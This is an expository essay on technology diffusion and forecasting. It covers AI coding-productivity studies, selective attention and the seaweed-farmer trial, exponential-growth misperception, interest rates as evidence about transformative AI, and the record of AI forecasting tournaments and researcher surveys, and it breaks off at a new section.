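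Quality still mattered. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly, and those they liked least rarely did well, but almost anything could happen to the rest. A forecaster who knew people's tastes perfectly could have ruled out some outcomes but not predicted the winner. In a later experiment, Salganik and Watts (2008) showed some visitors the popularity ranking in reverse. Some songs gained lasting popularity from the false ranking, but the best ones tended to recover.

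People readily imitate each other when choosing free songs, because a bad choice wastes only a minute or two and they have little else to go on. A firm buying production software has more to lose and can run a trial first. The experiment also concerned competition among songs, not whether people would listen to music at all. It supports Arthur's view that the winning version is hard to predict, but it is much weaker evidence that the spread of a useful technology as a whole depends on luck.

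### The dispute over AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing methods, developing products, adoption by users and the wider changes that follow, and they expect the later steps to take longest. People and institutions can change only so fast, and where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, users need proof that a system is reliable before they trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the number of people who have tried a chatbot is poor evidence of how much work depends on it.

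AI may spread faster than electricity did. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that AI runs on existing digital infrastructure and that people can use it by typing or speaking, without special training. Electricity needed power stations, wires and new factories. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in this view, but AI does differ from electricity in this respect.

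A stronger version of this argument is that AI can supply some of its own complements. In the past, firms needed skilled workers to figure out how to use a new technology. The economist Anton Korinek suggested to the Anthropic team that AI might do some of this work itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report that language models mainly drafted under human direction. It describes the full argument: very capable systems could adapt to each organisation, remove obstacles in their way and learn on the job, while competition would push firms to let them.

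The main disagreement is over which complements AI can supply. It can write the code that connects two databases or draft a training manual, but it can't license itself to practise medicine or decide who is liable for its mistakes. Many complements fall somewhere in between. Appel and colleagues concede that some firms may first need costly work on their data and organisation, because a model can't use information that exists only in employees' heads or in scattered files.

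The two sides are also partly talking about different systems. Advocates of fast diffusion often mean future AI that can do nearly all cognitive work, so slow progress with current tools does not refute them. Sarma and colleagues think the question may therefore stay open until much more capable systems exist. But if AI can remove the obstacles to its own adoption, some early signs should appear in software development, where workers already have the equipment and know how to automate tasks.

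### Doubling output at a software company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company gave its developers AI tools without spending limits. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it into the product.

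The company reached the target in the tenth month. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they first used it with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same in those months. On their preferred estimate, output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with accumulated use, reaching 1.46 times the earlier level by April 2026.

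The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Estimates of the average effect of adoption ranged from 14 to 42 percent depending on the method, and one of the lower estimates was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Developers can also inflate the number of pull requests by splitting up their work once managers make that number a target. The researchers found little sign of this. Splitting would have made the median pull request smaller, but it grew from 35 to 61 lines. They still consider their results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

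Several details fit the slow view. The announcement itself had little effect, and the gains came as people learned to use the tools or used them more. Adoption raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. In an earlier trial by METR, experienced developers working on their own open-source projects took 19 percent longer with AI tools. Firms with a lot of old code may therefore wait longer for the benefits, much like owners of serviceable steam factories.

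Review then became the bottleneck. The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, while its reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The company responded largely by automating review. The table shows the share of pull requests that received each kind of review, before and after.

| Kind of review | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89 | 68 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 21 |
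| Automated AI review | 19 | 84 |

This is some of the best evidence for the idea that AI can supply its own complements. Within months, the company was using AI to relieve a shortage that AI had created. It is less clear whether the substitute is good enough. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, but He and colleagues could not measure defects, outages or how hard the code will be to maintain, so some problems may appear only later.

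Ten months is very fast compared with the adoption of electricity, but this was a favourable case, and doubling the number of code changes is a much smaller step than transforming a firm. The doubling also does not mean that customers got twice as much useful software.

### From code to software that people use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines that last step in a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when AI tools were less common. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

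| What developers produce | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions of the software) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as review and the decision to launch. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, so extra code is a poor replacement for people's time in the later stages.

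A simplified version of their model shows how strong this limit is. Let $X$ be the amount of code, $H$ the human effort in the next stage and $Y$ the finished output, with both inputs equally important:

$$Y = \left(\frac{X^{-3}+H^{-3}}{2}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. When code ($X$) and human effort ($H$) both equal 1, output ($Y$) is also 1. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21 percent. Ten times as much code raises output by just under 26 percent, which is about the most that more code alone can add. Doubling both inputs doubles output. The return to better AI here depends mostly on whether it can take over some of the human effort.

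However, the researchers estimated the elasticity from the same shrinking gains it is supposed to explain. The gains would also shrink if the additional code were less useful. The software company's review queue is more direct evidence of a human bottleneck, but it comes from one firm.

Newer tools do not yet seem to have eased the limit on releases much. Autocomplete raised releases by about 10 percent, and agents that work alongside developers raised them by about 20 percent. Those gains account for the combined 30 percent increase, which leaves little for agents that work alone, although rounding could hide a small effect. The case for fast diffusion depends on this changing as agents improve.

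The size of the coding gain is uncertain. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI writes about 29 percent of Python functions in the United States and that this has raised quarterly output of online code by just 3.6 percent. Differences in tools and methods probably explain part of the gap between this estimate and others.

The effect on how much people use new software is weaker still. Demirer and colleagues also examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply on the Apple and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of the four. A growing share of new apps fail to reach even a modest audience.

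The additional apps may be poor, or good ones may need more than three months to find users. The data don't show which. Better AI might help if the apps are poor, but it may make little difference to how soon people find good ones. The figures also omit software that firms write for their own use, so they don't show whether companies like the one with the doubling target have made large gains.

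## How limited attention decides who notices a change

Much of the evidence about a new technology, such as prices, test scores and adoption surveys, is public, yet some people act on it years before others. One reason is that nobody has time to study everything. In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, Simon (1971) compared information to his neighbours' rabbits. Information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so attention becomes scarce as information multiplies, just as lettuce becomes scarce as rabbits multiply.

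Most of the burden of information therefore falls on the reader. According to the extracts in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), Simon suggested that his friends work out what a newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it. He also argued that a new information system saves an organisation attention only if it takes in more than it passes on. A research department that reads fifty reports and sends the director two pages meets this test. However, the department chooses what goes in the two pages, and it may leave out something that would have changed the director's mind.

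### A model of selective attention

Schwartzstein (2009), in *Selective Attention and Learning*, modelled how such an omission can last. A person repeatedly predicts an outcome from two facts, $x$ and $z$. He always notices $x$, but he records $z$ only if

$$\hat\pi > b$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is his current probability that $z$ is useful for the prediction, and $b$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the busier he is. After each outcome he updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, but he can use only what he recorded.

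Suppose $b$ is 0.2 and he starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that $z$ matters. He doesn't record $z$, so after a thousand outcomes he still puts the chance at 10 percent. A colleague who starts at 30 percent does record $z$ and will probably discover that it matters. But if a misleading run of early cases lowers her estimate below 20 percent, she too stops recording it and never learns that $z$ matters.

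Schwartzstein gives the example of a student who wants to predict whether people will be friendly. Everyone is friendly during recreation and unfriendly at work, but the student records only whether each person is a professor. The table breaks down the student's conversations.

| Share of conversations (%) | Not a professor | Professor |
|---|---|---|
| At work | 25 | 25 |
| During recreation | 40 | 10 |

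In his experience, 29 percent of conversations with professors are friendly (10 out of 35), compared with 62 percent of conversations with other people (40 out of 65). He concludes that professors are unfriendly, and more conversations make him surer. An investor could make the same mistake about a technology. If she records which firms tried it but not whether they had the necessary complements, she may blame the technology for failures caused by missing complements.

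The result depends on Schwartzstein's assumption that people ignore gaps in their records. A more sophisticated student might notice that professors are sometimes friendly and sometimes not, and suspect that something he had not recorded explained the difference. Schwartzstein thinks the simpler assumption is more realistic.

Schwartzstein also considers a person who is busier on some days than others. That person records $z$ on quiet days and eventually learns that it matters. He learns faster when the outcomes are harder to explain without $z$, but the size of his error does not affect how quickly he learns. A very serious mistake can therefore last a long time if the wrong explanation fits the facts reasonably well. Schwartzstein suggests that this may be why professional baseball teams undervalued certain batting skills for decades, as Michael Lewis described in *Moneyball*, even though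 the statistics were available.

### Seaweed farmers and pod size

In *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) tested these ideas with seaweed farmers in the Indonesian district of Nusa Penida. The farmers cut raw seaweed into pieces called pods, attach them to lines in shallow water and harvest them after about five weeks. They had grown seaweed for 18 years on average, with many harvests a year, so they had plenty of chances to learn.

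The researchers first asked 489 farmers about their methods. Nearly all could give the distance between their lines, but 86 percent could not say how large their pods were, and 87 percent would not guess the best size. Because pod sizes varied a lot within a single plot, each farmer could have compared the results of different sizes every season, but did not.

The team then ran trials on the plots of 117 randomly chosen farmers. For 65, it sorted pods the farmers had cut as usual into small, medium and large, and planted each size on separate lines. For the other 52, it planted pods of set weights over a wider range and compared spacings of 15 and 20 centimetres. The farmers were there for the planting and weighing and had access to all the raw data.

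Pod size affected income. In the first group, a typical farmer could have earned about 7 percent more by always using whichever of his own sizes did best. In the second group, which tried a wider range of sizes, the gain was about 38 percent. Farmers had ignored pod size but paid attention to spacing. The better spacing for 80 percent of farmers was 15 centimetres, and most of them already used it. The income gains are predictions from the trial yields, since nobody measured later incomes, and they assume that seaweed prices would not fall if everyone harvested more.

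Taking part in the trial had no significant effect on the farmers' methods. The researchers then gave each farmer a table of the results from his own plot, pointed out which size had done best and talked it through with him. About two months later, 11 percent of a control group reported having changed a technique, and the farmers in the trial were about 16 percentage points more likely to report a change. Their pods were also about 7 grams heavier relative to the control group's. The average pod in the first survey weighed 106 grams.

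The 7-gram estimate is weak evidence, since it is significant only at the 10 percent level, and not even at that level in a stricter version of the analysis. It may also understate the response, because the best size for some farmers was smaller than the one they used. The change in measured pod size between the two follow-up surveys is more convincing, with a p-value of 0.003. But the farmers had taken part in the trial before they received the table, so some of the change could be slow learning from the trial itself.

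*Learning Through Noticing* studies an old technology because long experience with it rules out a simple lack of data. It suggests that ordinary models of learning may better suit new technologies, such as hybrid seed in the 1920s. In a technology's early years, people often lack data as well as attention. Forecasters can still use the study's lesson that people who ignore an important variable may gain little from more data but a lot from a short summary. However, the researchers already suspected that pod size mattered. An observer of a new technology does not know which neglected variables matter, and watching all of them would produce many false alarms.

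### Exponential growth

People can also look at the right figures and misjudge them. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a series of numbers that grew exponentially and asked them to continue it by intuition. Ninety percent gave an answer less than half the correct value.

*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* measures how much people underestimate exponential growth. If a quantity multiplies by $e^b$ at each step, people's answers fit a growth factor of about $e^{\beta b}$, where $\beta$ is typically below 0.2. If something doubles every year and $\beta$ is 0.2, people would expect it to grow by 15 percent a year, since $2^{0.2}$ is about 1.15. Over five years they would expect it to double, when it would actually become 32 times as large. Giving people more data points did not improve their estimates.

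*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found that people extrapolated falling series considerably better than rising ones, and about a quarter of them got the falling series right. This suggests that a forecaster should plot the cost of a computation as well as the number of computations a dollar buys, although the two contain the same information.

Stating the doubling time also helps, according to *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*. Participants in the experiment considered a disease that would reach about 1 million cases in 30 days. The table shows how many underestimated its growth.

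| Question | Told the growth rate (%) | Told the doubling time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| How many cases will there be after 30 days? | 90 | 67 |
| How long will it take to reach 1 million cases? | 42 | 21 |

For the first question, the median answer was 15,000 cases when people were given a growth rate and 256,000 when they were given a doubling time. For the second, the median answer was exactly right in both versions. People seem to reason much better about dates than about quantities. METR already reports the growth of its time horizon as a doubling time. On this evidence, it would also help to ask when the horizon will reach a month rather than how long it will be in two years.

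These experiments show that people miscalculate exponential growth, but calculation is only part of forecasting. The questions had a correct answer because the experimenters had decided that growth would continue. With a real technology, someone who guesses below the exponential trend may be bad at compounding or may expect growth to slow, sometimes with good reason.

### Demand that investors could foresee

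Inattention should be hard to find in financial markets, because anyone who notices what others have missed can profit from it. DellaVigna and Pollet (2007), in *Demographics and Industry Returns*, looked for inattention to demographic change, which is unusually easy to predict. Once a large generation is born, anyone can predict that it will need toys, then bicycles, then life insurance and eventually nursing homes.

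They explain the test with school buses. Suppose the number of births jumps in 2004, so demand for buses will rise in 2010. If investors see this at once, the shares of bus makers rise in 2004 and give normal returns after that. But if investors look only five years ahead, the shares rise in 2005, when 2010 is five years away. In that case, anyone who had read the birth figures could have bought the shares cheaply in 2004.

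DellaVigna and Pollet applied the idea to 48 American industries between 1939 and 2003. They predicted the size of each age group from birth and death rates, used household surveys to estimate how much each age group buys of each product, and combined the two into a forecast of demand. They used only information available at the time.

Expected demand five to ten years ahead predicted an industry's share returns, but expected demand over the next five years did not, which suggests that prices already reflected the nearer demand. For each extra percentage point of annual growth in this later demand, an industry's shares returned 5 to 10 percentage points more in a year than a standard risk model predicts. Buying the industries with the best long-term prospects and betting against those with the worst earned about 6 percent a year after adjusting for risk. DellaVigna and Pollet point out that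 five years is also the longest period for which stock analysts forecast earnings.

The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because all 48 industries were responding to the same few waves of births over the 64 years. Births in the United States fell in the 1930s, boomed in the 1950s, fell again in the 1960s and early 1970s, and recovered in the 1980s. The main result is only marginally significant once the analysis allows for differences between years. The extra returns might also be a reward for some risk that the model leaves out, or might arise because fund managers know about the distant future but are judged on the next few years. DellaVigna and Pollet prefer inattention as the explanation but concede that they can't rule out a missing risk factor.

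If this is right, investors can overlook a development more than five years away even when it is nearly certain. The arrival of a transformative technology is far less certain than the ageing of people already alive, so it should be at least as easy to overlook.

### AI and real interest rates

This matters for an argument that uses financial markets to forecast AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, would be high if investors expected transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead. In both cases lenders become scarce and interest rates rise. A simple formula, the Ramsey rule, expresses this:

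$$r = \rho + \frac{g}{\sigma}$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate and $g$ is the growth rate of consumption. The term $\rho$ measures how much people prefer the present to the future, and it rises if they think they may not survive. The term $\sigma$ measures how willing they are to move consumption from one year to another. If $\rho$ is 1 percent and $\sigma$ is 1, growth of 1 percent a year gives an interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

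Actual rates were far below that. In a less technical essay on the same argument, Chow and colleagues reported a US 30-year real rate of 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. They argued that either transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or markets are badly wrong and anyone who realises this can make a lot of money by betting that rates will rise.

They also found that countries and periods with higher real rates tended to have faster growth afterwards. This supports the theory, but inflation-linked bonds provide only a few decades of data from a small number of countries, and the ten- and twenty-year periods overlap. None of those periods included growth anywhere near 30 percent.

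The 31 percent figure also assumes that investors are certain. When they are not, the interest rate over $T$ years depends on the average value of an extra dollar at the end, and a dollar is worth most in the futures where people are poorest. With $\sigma$ equal to 1, the rate is

$$r = \rho - \frac{1}{T}\ln E\left[\frac{C_0}{C_T}\right]$$

where $C_0$ is consumption now, $C_T$ is consumption in $T$ years and $E$ is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. Suppose growth will be 2 percent a year for the next 30 years unless transformative AI arrives in year 20, in which case it will be 30 percent for the last ten. The table shows the 30-year rate for different beliefs about AI, with $\rho$ at 1 percent and continuous compounding.

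| Probability of transformative AI in year 20 (%) | 0 | 10 | 50 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year real interest rate (%) | 3.0 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.3 |

A 10 percent chance adds only a third of a percentage point to interest rates, and in this example it would add only about 0.35 points even if the technology arrived tomorrow. To detect such a small effect, an observer would need to know almost exactly what the rate would have been without AI, which is hard because ageing populations and many other things also affect rates. Low rates are therefore reasonable evidence that investors as a group do not consider transformative AI likely, but weak evidence about whether they give it a 10 percent chance or none.

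Inattention weakens the argument further. Chow and colleagues accept that interest rates would not move if nobody in the economy foresaw the coming change, but they reply that rates can move even if ordinary households don't foresee it, as long as investors in financial markets do. The demographic study gives reason to doubt that investors always look far enough ahead. If the five-year limit it found applies to interest rates, low rates would be poor evidence about AI in 2045, but AI that was about to transform the economy within three years should still affect them. However, the study found that limit in the shares of companies that make toys and nursing-home beds, and investors in government bonds may behave differently.

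Some bond investors seem to pay attention to AI. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, notes that Andrews and Farboodi found that American bond yields fell around the release of mostly proprietary AI models. He added open models, which anyone can download and modify, and found that long-term yields moved in opposite directions after the two kinds of release. This pattern would not appear if all investors ignored AI, although it is hard to be sure that the releases caused it. The simple theory also predicts that yields rise after an AI advance, not that they fall.

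Economists disagree about how transformative AI would affect interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which transformative AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In his model people differ from one another, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets rises from 6 percent to over 20, which is consistent with investors paying a lot for safety. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) instead gives interest rates of about 35 percent once the technology has arrived and growth has reached 30 percent. Chow and colleagues also mention that rates would stay the same if AI created so many desirable new products that an extra dollar remained as valuable to the rich people of the future as it is today.

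If economists can't agree on whether interest rates would rise or fall, low rates can't settle how soon AI will transform the economy. Low rates are some evidence that most investors don't expect the transformation soon. They are weaker evidence that it won't happen soon, since the investors whose trades set rates may not have considered the question.

### What chief executives write about

Managers also have to choose what to follow, and their annual letters to shareholders record what they thought worth mentioning. Kaplan, Murray and Henderson used these letters in *Discontinuities and Senior Management* (2003) to study how 15 large drug companies responded to biotechnology. They measured senior managers' recognition of the new field by how the letters referred to it, and the companies' response by their biotechnology patents. Companies whose managers showed more recognition tended to patent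 more.

Eggers and Kaplan (2009), in *Cognition and Renewal*, used a similar measure for the chief executives of communications firms to study when those firms entered the fibre optics market. Firms entered sooner when their chief executives paid more attention to the new technology, and later when the executives concentrated on existing technologies.

Attention may not have made the firms move, because a firm's skills could explain both its attention and its move. Imagine 100 firms, half of which employ people who understand the new technology. Among these skilled firms, 80 percent of chief executives write about the technology in their letters and 60 percent of firms enter the market, whether or not the chief executive wrote about it. Among the others, 20 percent of chief executives write about it and 10 percent of firms enter, again regardless of the letters. Attention has no effect in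 this example, yet half of the 50 firms whose chief executives mention the technology enter the market, compared with a fifth of the other 50.

Comparing firms with similar skills would separate the effect of attention from the effect of skill, if researchers could measure skill accurately. Patents are the obvious measure, but a firm may already employ the right engineers before they have patented anything. Skills and attention also affect each other over time, because a chief executive interested in fibre optics may hire engineers whose work later keeps her attention on it.

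Letters can also describe decisions the company has already made. A board might approve a fibre-optic product in March, the chief executive might praise the technology in the next annual letter, and the product might go on sale two years later. The letter would then precede the company's entry into the market without causing it. Using letters from several years earlier reduces this problem, though some projects take longer than that to reach the market. The letters are also written to impress investors, so they may show what a chief executive wants to be seen to care about.

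The seaweed trial avoided most of these difficulties because the researchers chose at random who would take part. The closest equivalent for firms would be a change in the chief executive's attention unrelated to the firm's skills or plans, such as when a chief executive dies suddenly and the successor has different interests. Without such a change, the two studies are good evidence that attention and early action occur together, but much weaker evidence that one causes the other.

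A forecaster may not need to know the cause. Even if skill explains everything, the letters can help predict which firms will adopt a technology, provided that they appear early enough and only some firms mention it. If nearly every chief executive mentions AI, a mention no longer helps to identify the firms that will use it. The cause matters far more to a board that hopes to speed up its firm by telling the chief executive to pay attention, since that would achieve little if the firm lacked people who could do the work.

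## Whether the people closest to AI foresaw its progress

AI researchers read new papers early, test unreleased models and know the people who build them, so they should be among the first to notice fast progress. The seaweed farmers give some reason to doubt this, because they handled their crop every day and still overlooked the size of its pods. People who choose to work on AI may also expect fast progress out of enthusiasm, so a correct forecast from one of them could come from close attention or from enthusiasm that happened to match events.

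### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast developments in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in one of these subjects. Others were superforecasters, who had a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments but were usually not specialists. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores their forecasts on the 38 of the 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI actually achieved.

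| What AI achieved | Domain experts (%) | Superforecasters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0 | 7.2 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5 | 20.1 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| Average | 24.6 | 9.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. All four results came from better language models, so anyone who expected those models to improve quickly would have done well on every question. Together, the results may therefore favour the experts little more than a single question would, with a ratio of about three. If the questions were independent,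 we could multiply the ratios to get about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

The experts were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $3.50 among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters. Plants that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The experts had predicted 600,000 tonnes and the superforecasters 320,000.

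In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. Specialists may tend to be optimistic about their own subject, which would have made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' in AI but not in climate technology. Two climate questions are too few to establish such a tendency, but they make the experts' better record on AI less impressive.

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

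The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change algorithm must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, because scores rose a lot. Accuracy therefore differed on AI despite being equal overall, but a forecaster's general record would not have shown who would be right about AI.

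### The benchmark contests of 2021 to 2023

Earlier contests help to explain the gap. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt used Hypermind, a forecasting platform, to pay for forecasts of the best scores on several benchmarks. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) and the AI blog Planned Obsolescence describe what happened.

| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 (%) | Forecast for June 2022 (%) | Result in June 2022 (%) | Result in June 2023 (%) |
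|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 7 | 13 | 50 | 70 |
| MMLU | 44 | 57 | 68 | 86 |

The Hypermind forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would score above 20 percent on MATH by June 2022. People closer to AI did no better at that stage. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the forecasters did, and he had the impression that most of his colleagues expected less than he did. The researchers who created MATH had written that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew.

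Steinhardt did much better a year later, with forecasts published in July 2022 for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, which means he had given a 41 percent chance to a lower score, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, was slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters missed again on MMLU, where the result fell far outside their predicted range.

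Before the 2024 results were known, Steinhardt also compared the 2022 tournament's forecasts for that year with Metaculus's latest forecast, which had a year of extra information. A well-calibrated forecaster's 95th percentile should have a 5 percent chance of being too low. Metaculus's forecast gave the superforecasters' 95th percentile a 25 percent chance of being too low on MATH and a 50 percent chance on MMLU. The AI experts were also overconfident, but less so, with chances of 15 and 30 percent.

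Part of the reason was Minerva, a language model that raised the record on MATH from 7 to 50 percent shortly before the tournament's first forecasts were due. In that first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was 55 percent, barely above Minerva's score. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva in time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts considerably in the final round, about three months later, but they still expected less progress than the experts. Not having heard the news therefore probably explains some of the early gap, but not all of it.

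A few people also had information that was not public. One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the tournament commented under Steinhardt's article that they had known GPT-4's MMLU result many months before its release, and so had not answered that question. If other participants with such knowledge answered it, the experts' record partly reflects access to private information. That access would be useful to a company choosing whom to consult, but it is not evidence of how well people notice change from public information.

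### Surveys of machine-learning researchers

Tournaments attract people who like forecasting, while surveys reach more ordinary researchers, whose record is much more erratic. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared their median dates with events up to 2023. Their dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six, and he found no consistent bias in either direction. They had even given 2023 as the date for the essay.

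Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different researchers. This time nine milestones arrived earlier than the median forecast and none arrived later. Eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90 percent intervals. Alexander and his fellow judges ruled that ChatGPT reached five of the milestones about three months after the survey closed. The researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

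At least three of the nine milestones had already been reached when the researchers answered. A program called Pluribus had beaten leading poker players in 2019, yet the median forecast for that milestone was 2027. Researchers who publish in machine learning evidently do not follow all of it. Some respondents may have assumed that the question meant something harder, since it would be odd to ask about a past event. But that would not explain their similar errors about the milestones that ChatGPT was about to reach, which were still in the future.

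Alexander suspects that the success of the first survey was partly luck. Researchers may give a number of years that sounds reasonable for a difficult but possible task, and give much the same number whenever they are asked. If they always answered "in about six years" and the event happened in 2023, a 2017 survey would look remarkably accurate and a 2022 survey would look foolish. The real answers were between this extreme and a fixed date. Over the six years between the surveys, the predicted date of the median milestone moved three years later.

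The researchers' answers also depend heavily on wording. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines could do so for every occupation. The first group gave a 50 percent chance of this happening by 2047 and the second by 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks.

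Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers to the two questions are 69 years apart. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations came after questions about four specific jobs, including truck driver and surgeon. A smaller change of wording also had a large effect on answers to the question about tasks. Researchers asked to name the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

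A single date from such a survey is therefore weak evidence of what researchers believe, and even weaker evidence of what will happen. Changes between surveys with the same wording are more informative. The forecast date for machines doing every task moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT appeared. Researchers as a group seem to have revised their views only after they were surprised.

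### The AI Digest survey

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI's progress during 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and 73 percent reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually no more than five years. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

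| Question | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
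| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good for a year of rapid change. Two were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low, with the largest error on Cybench. Some respondents had thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores because these would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks. Forecasting became a little easier while the survey was open, because OpenAI announced that its o3 model had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24 percent. AI Digest updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened, so later respondents had better information.

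The revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure. Its starting value of $4.7 billion was several months out of date, and a current one would have been about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the current value would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8 times. People who already believed strongly in AI had underestimated how much customers would pay for it and overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

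They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings in three areas. Their median probabilities were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models' autonomy, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time. Three questions about one company's ratings prove little, but the result is consistent with the weaker results outside the benchmarks.

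Among respondents, who already followed AI closely, greater enthusiasm did not make forecasts more accurate. Those who expected machines to outperform people by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the rest and were slightly less accurate, by a margin that could be chance. The survey had no group of equally skilled forecasters who pay little attention to AI, so it can't show how much attention helped.

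### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel was designed to provide such comparisons over several years. Every month the Forecasting Research Institute asks AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. The table gives median forecasts from 2026. The first three rows come from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports on a survey from April and May. The last comes from *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions.

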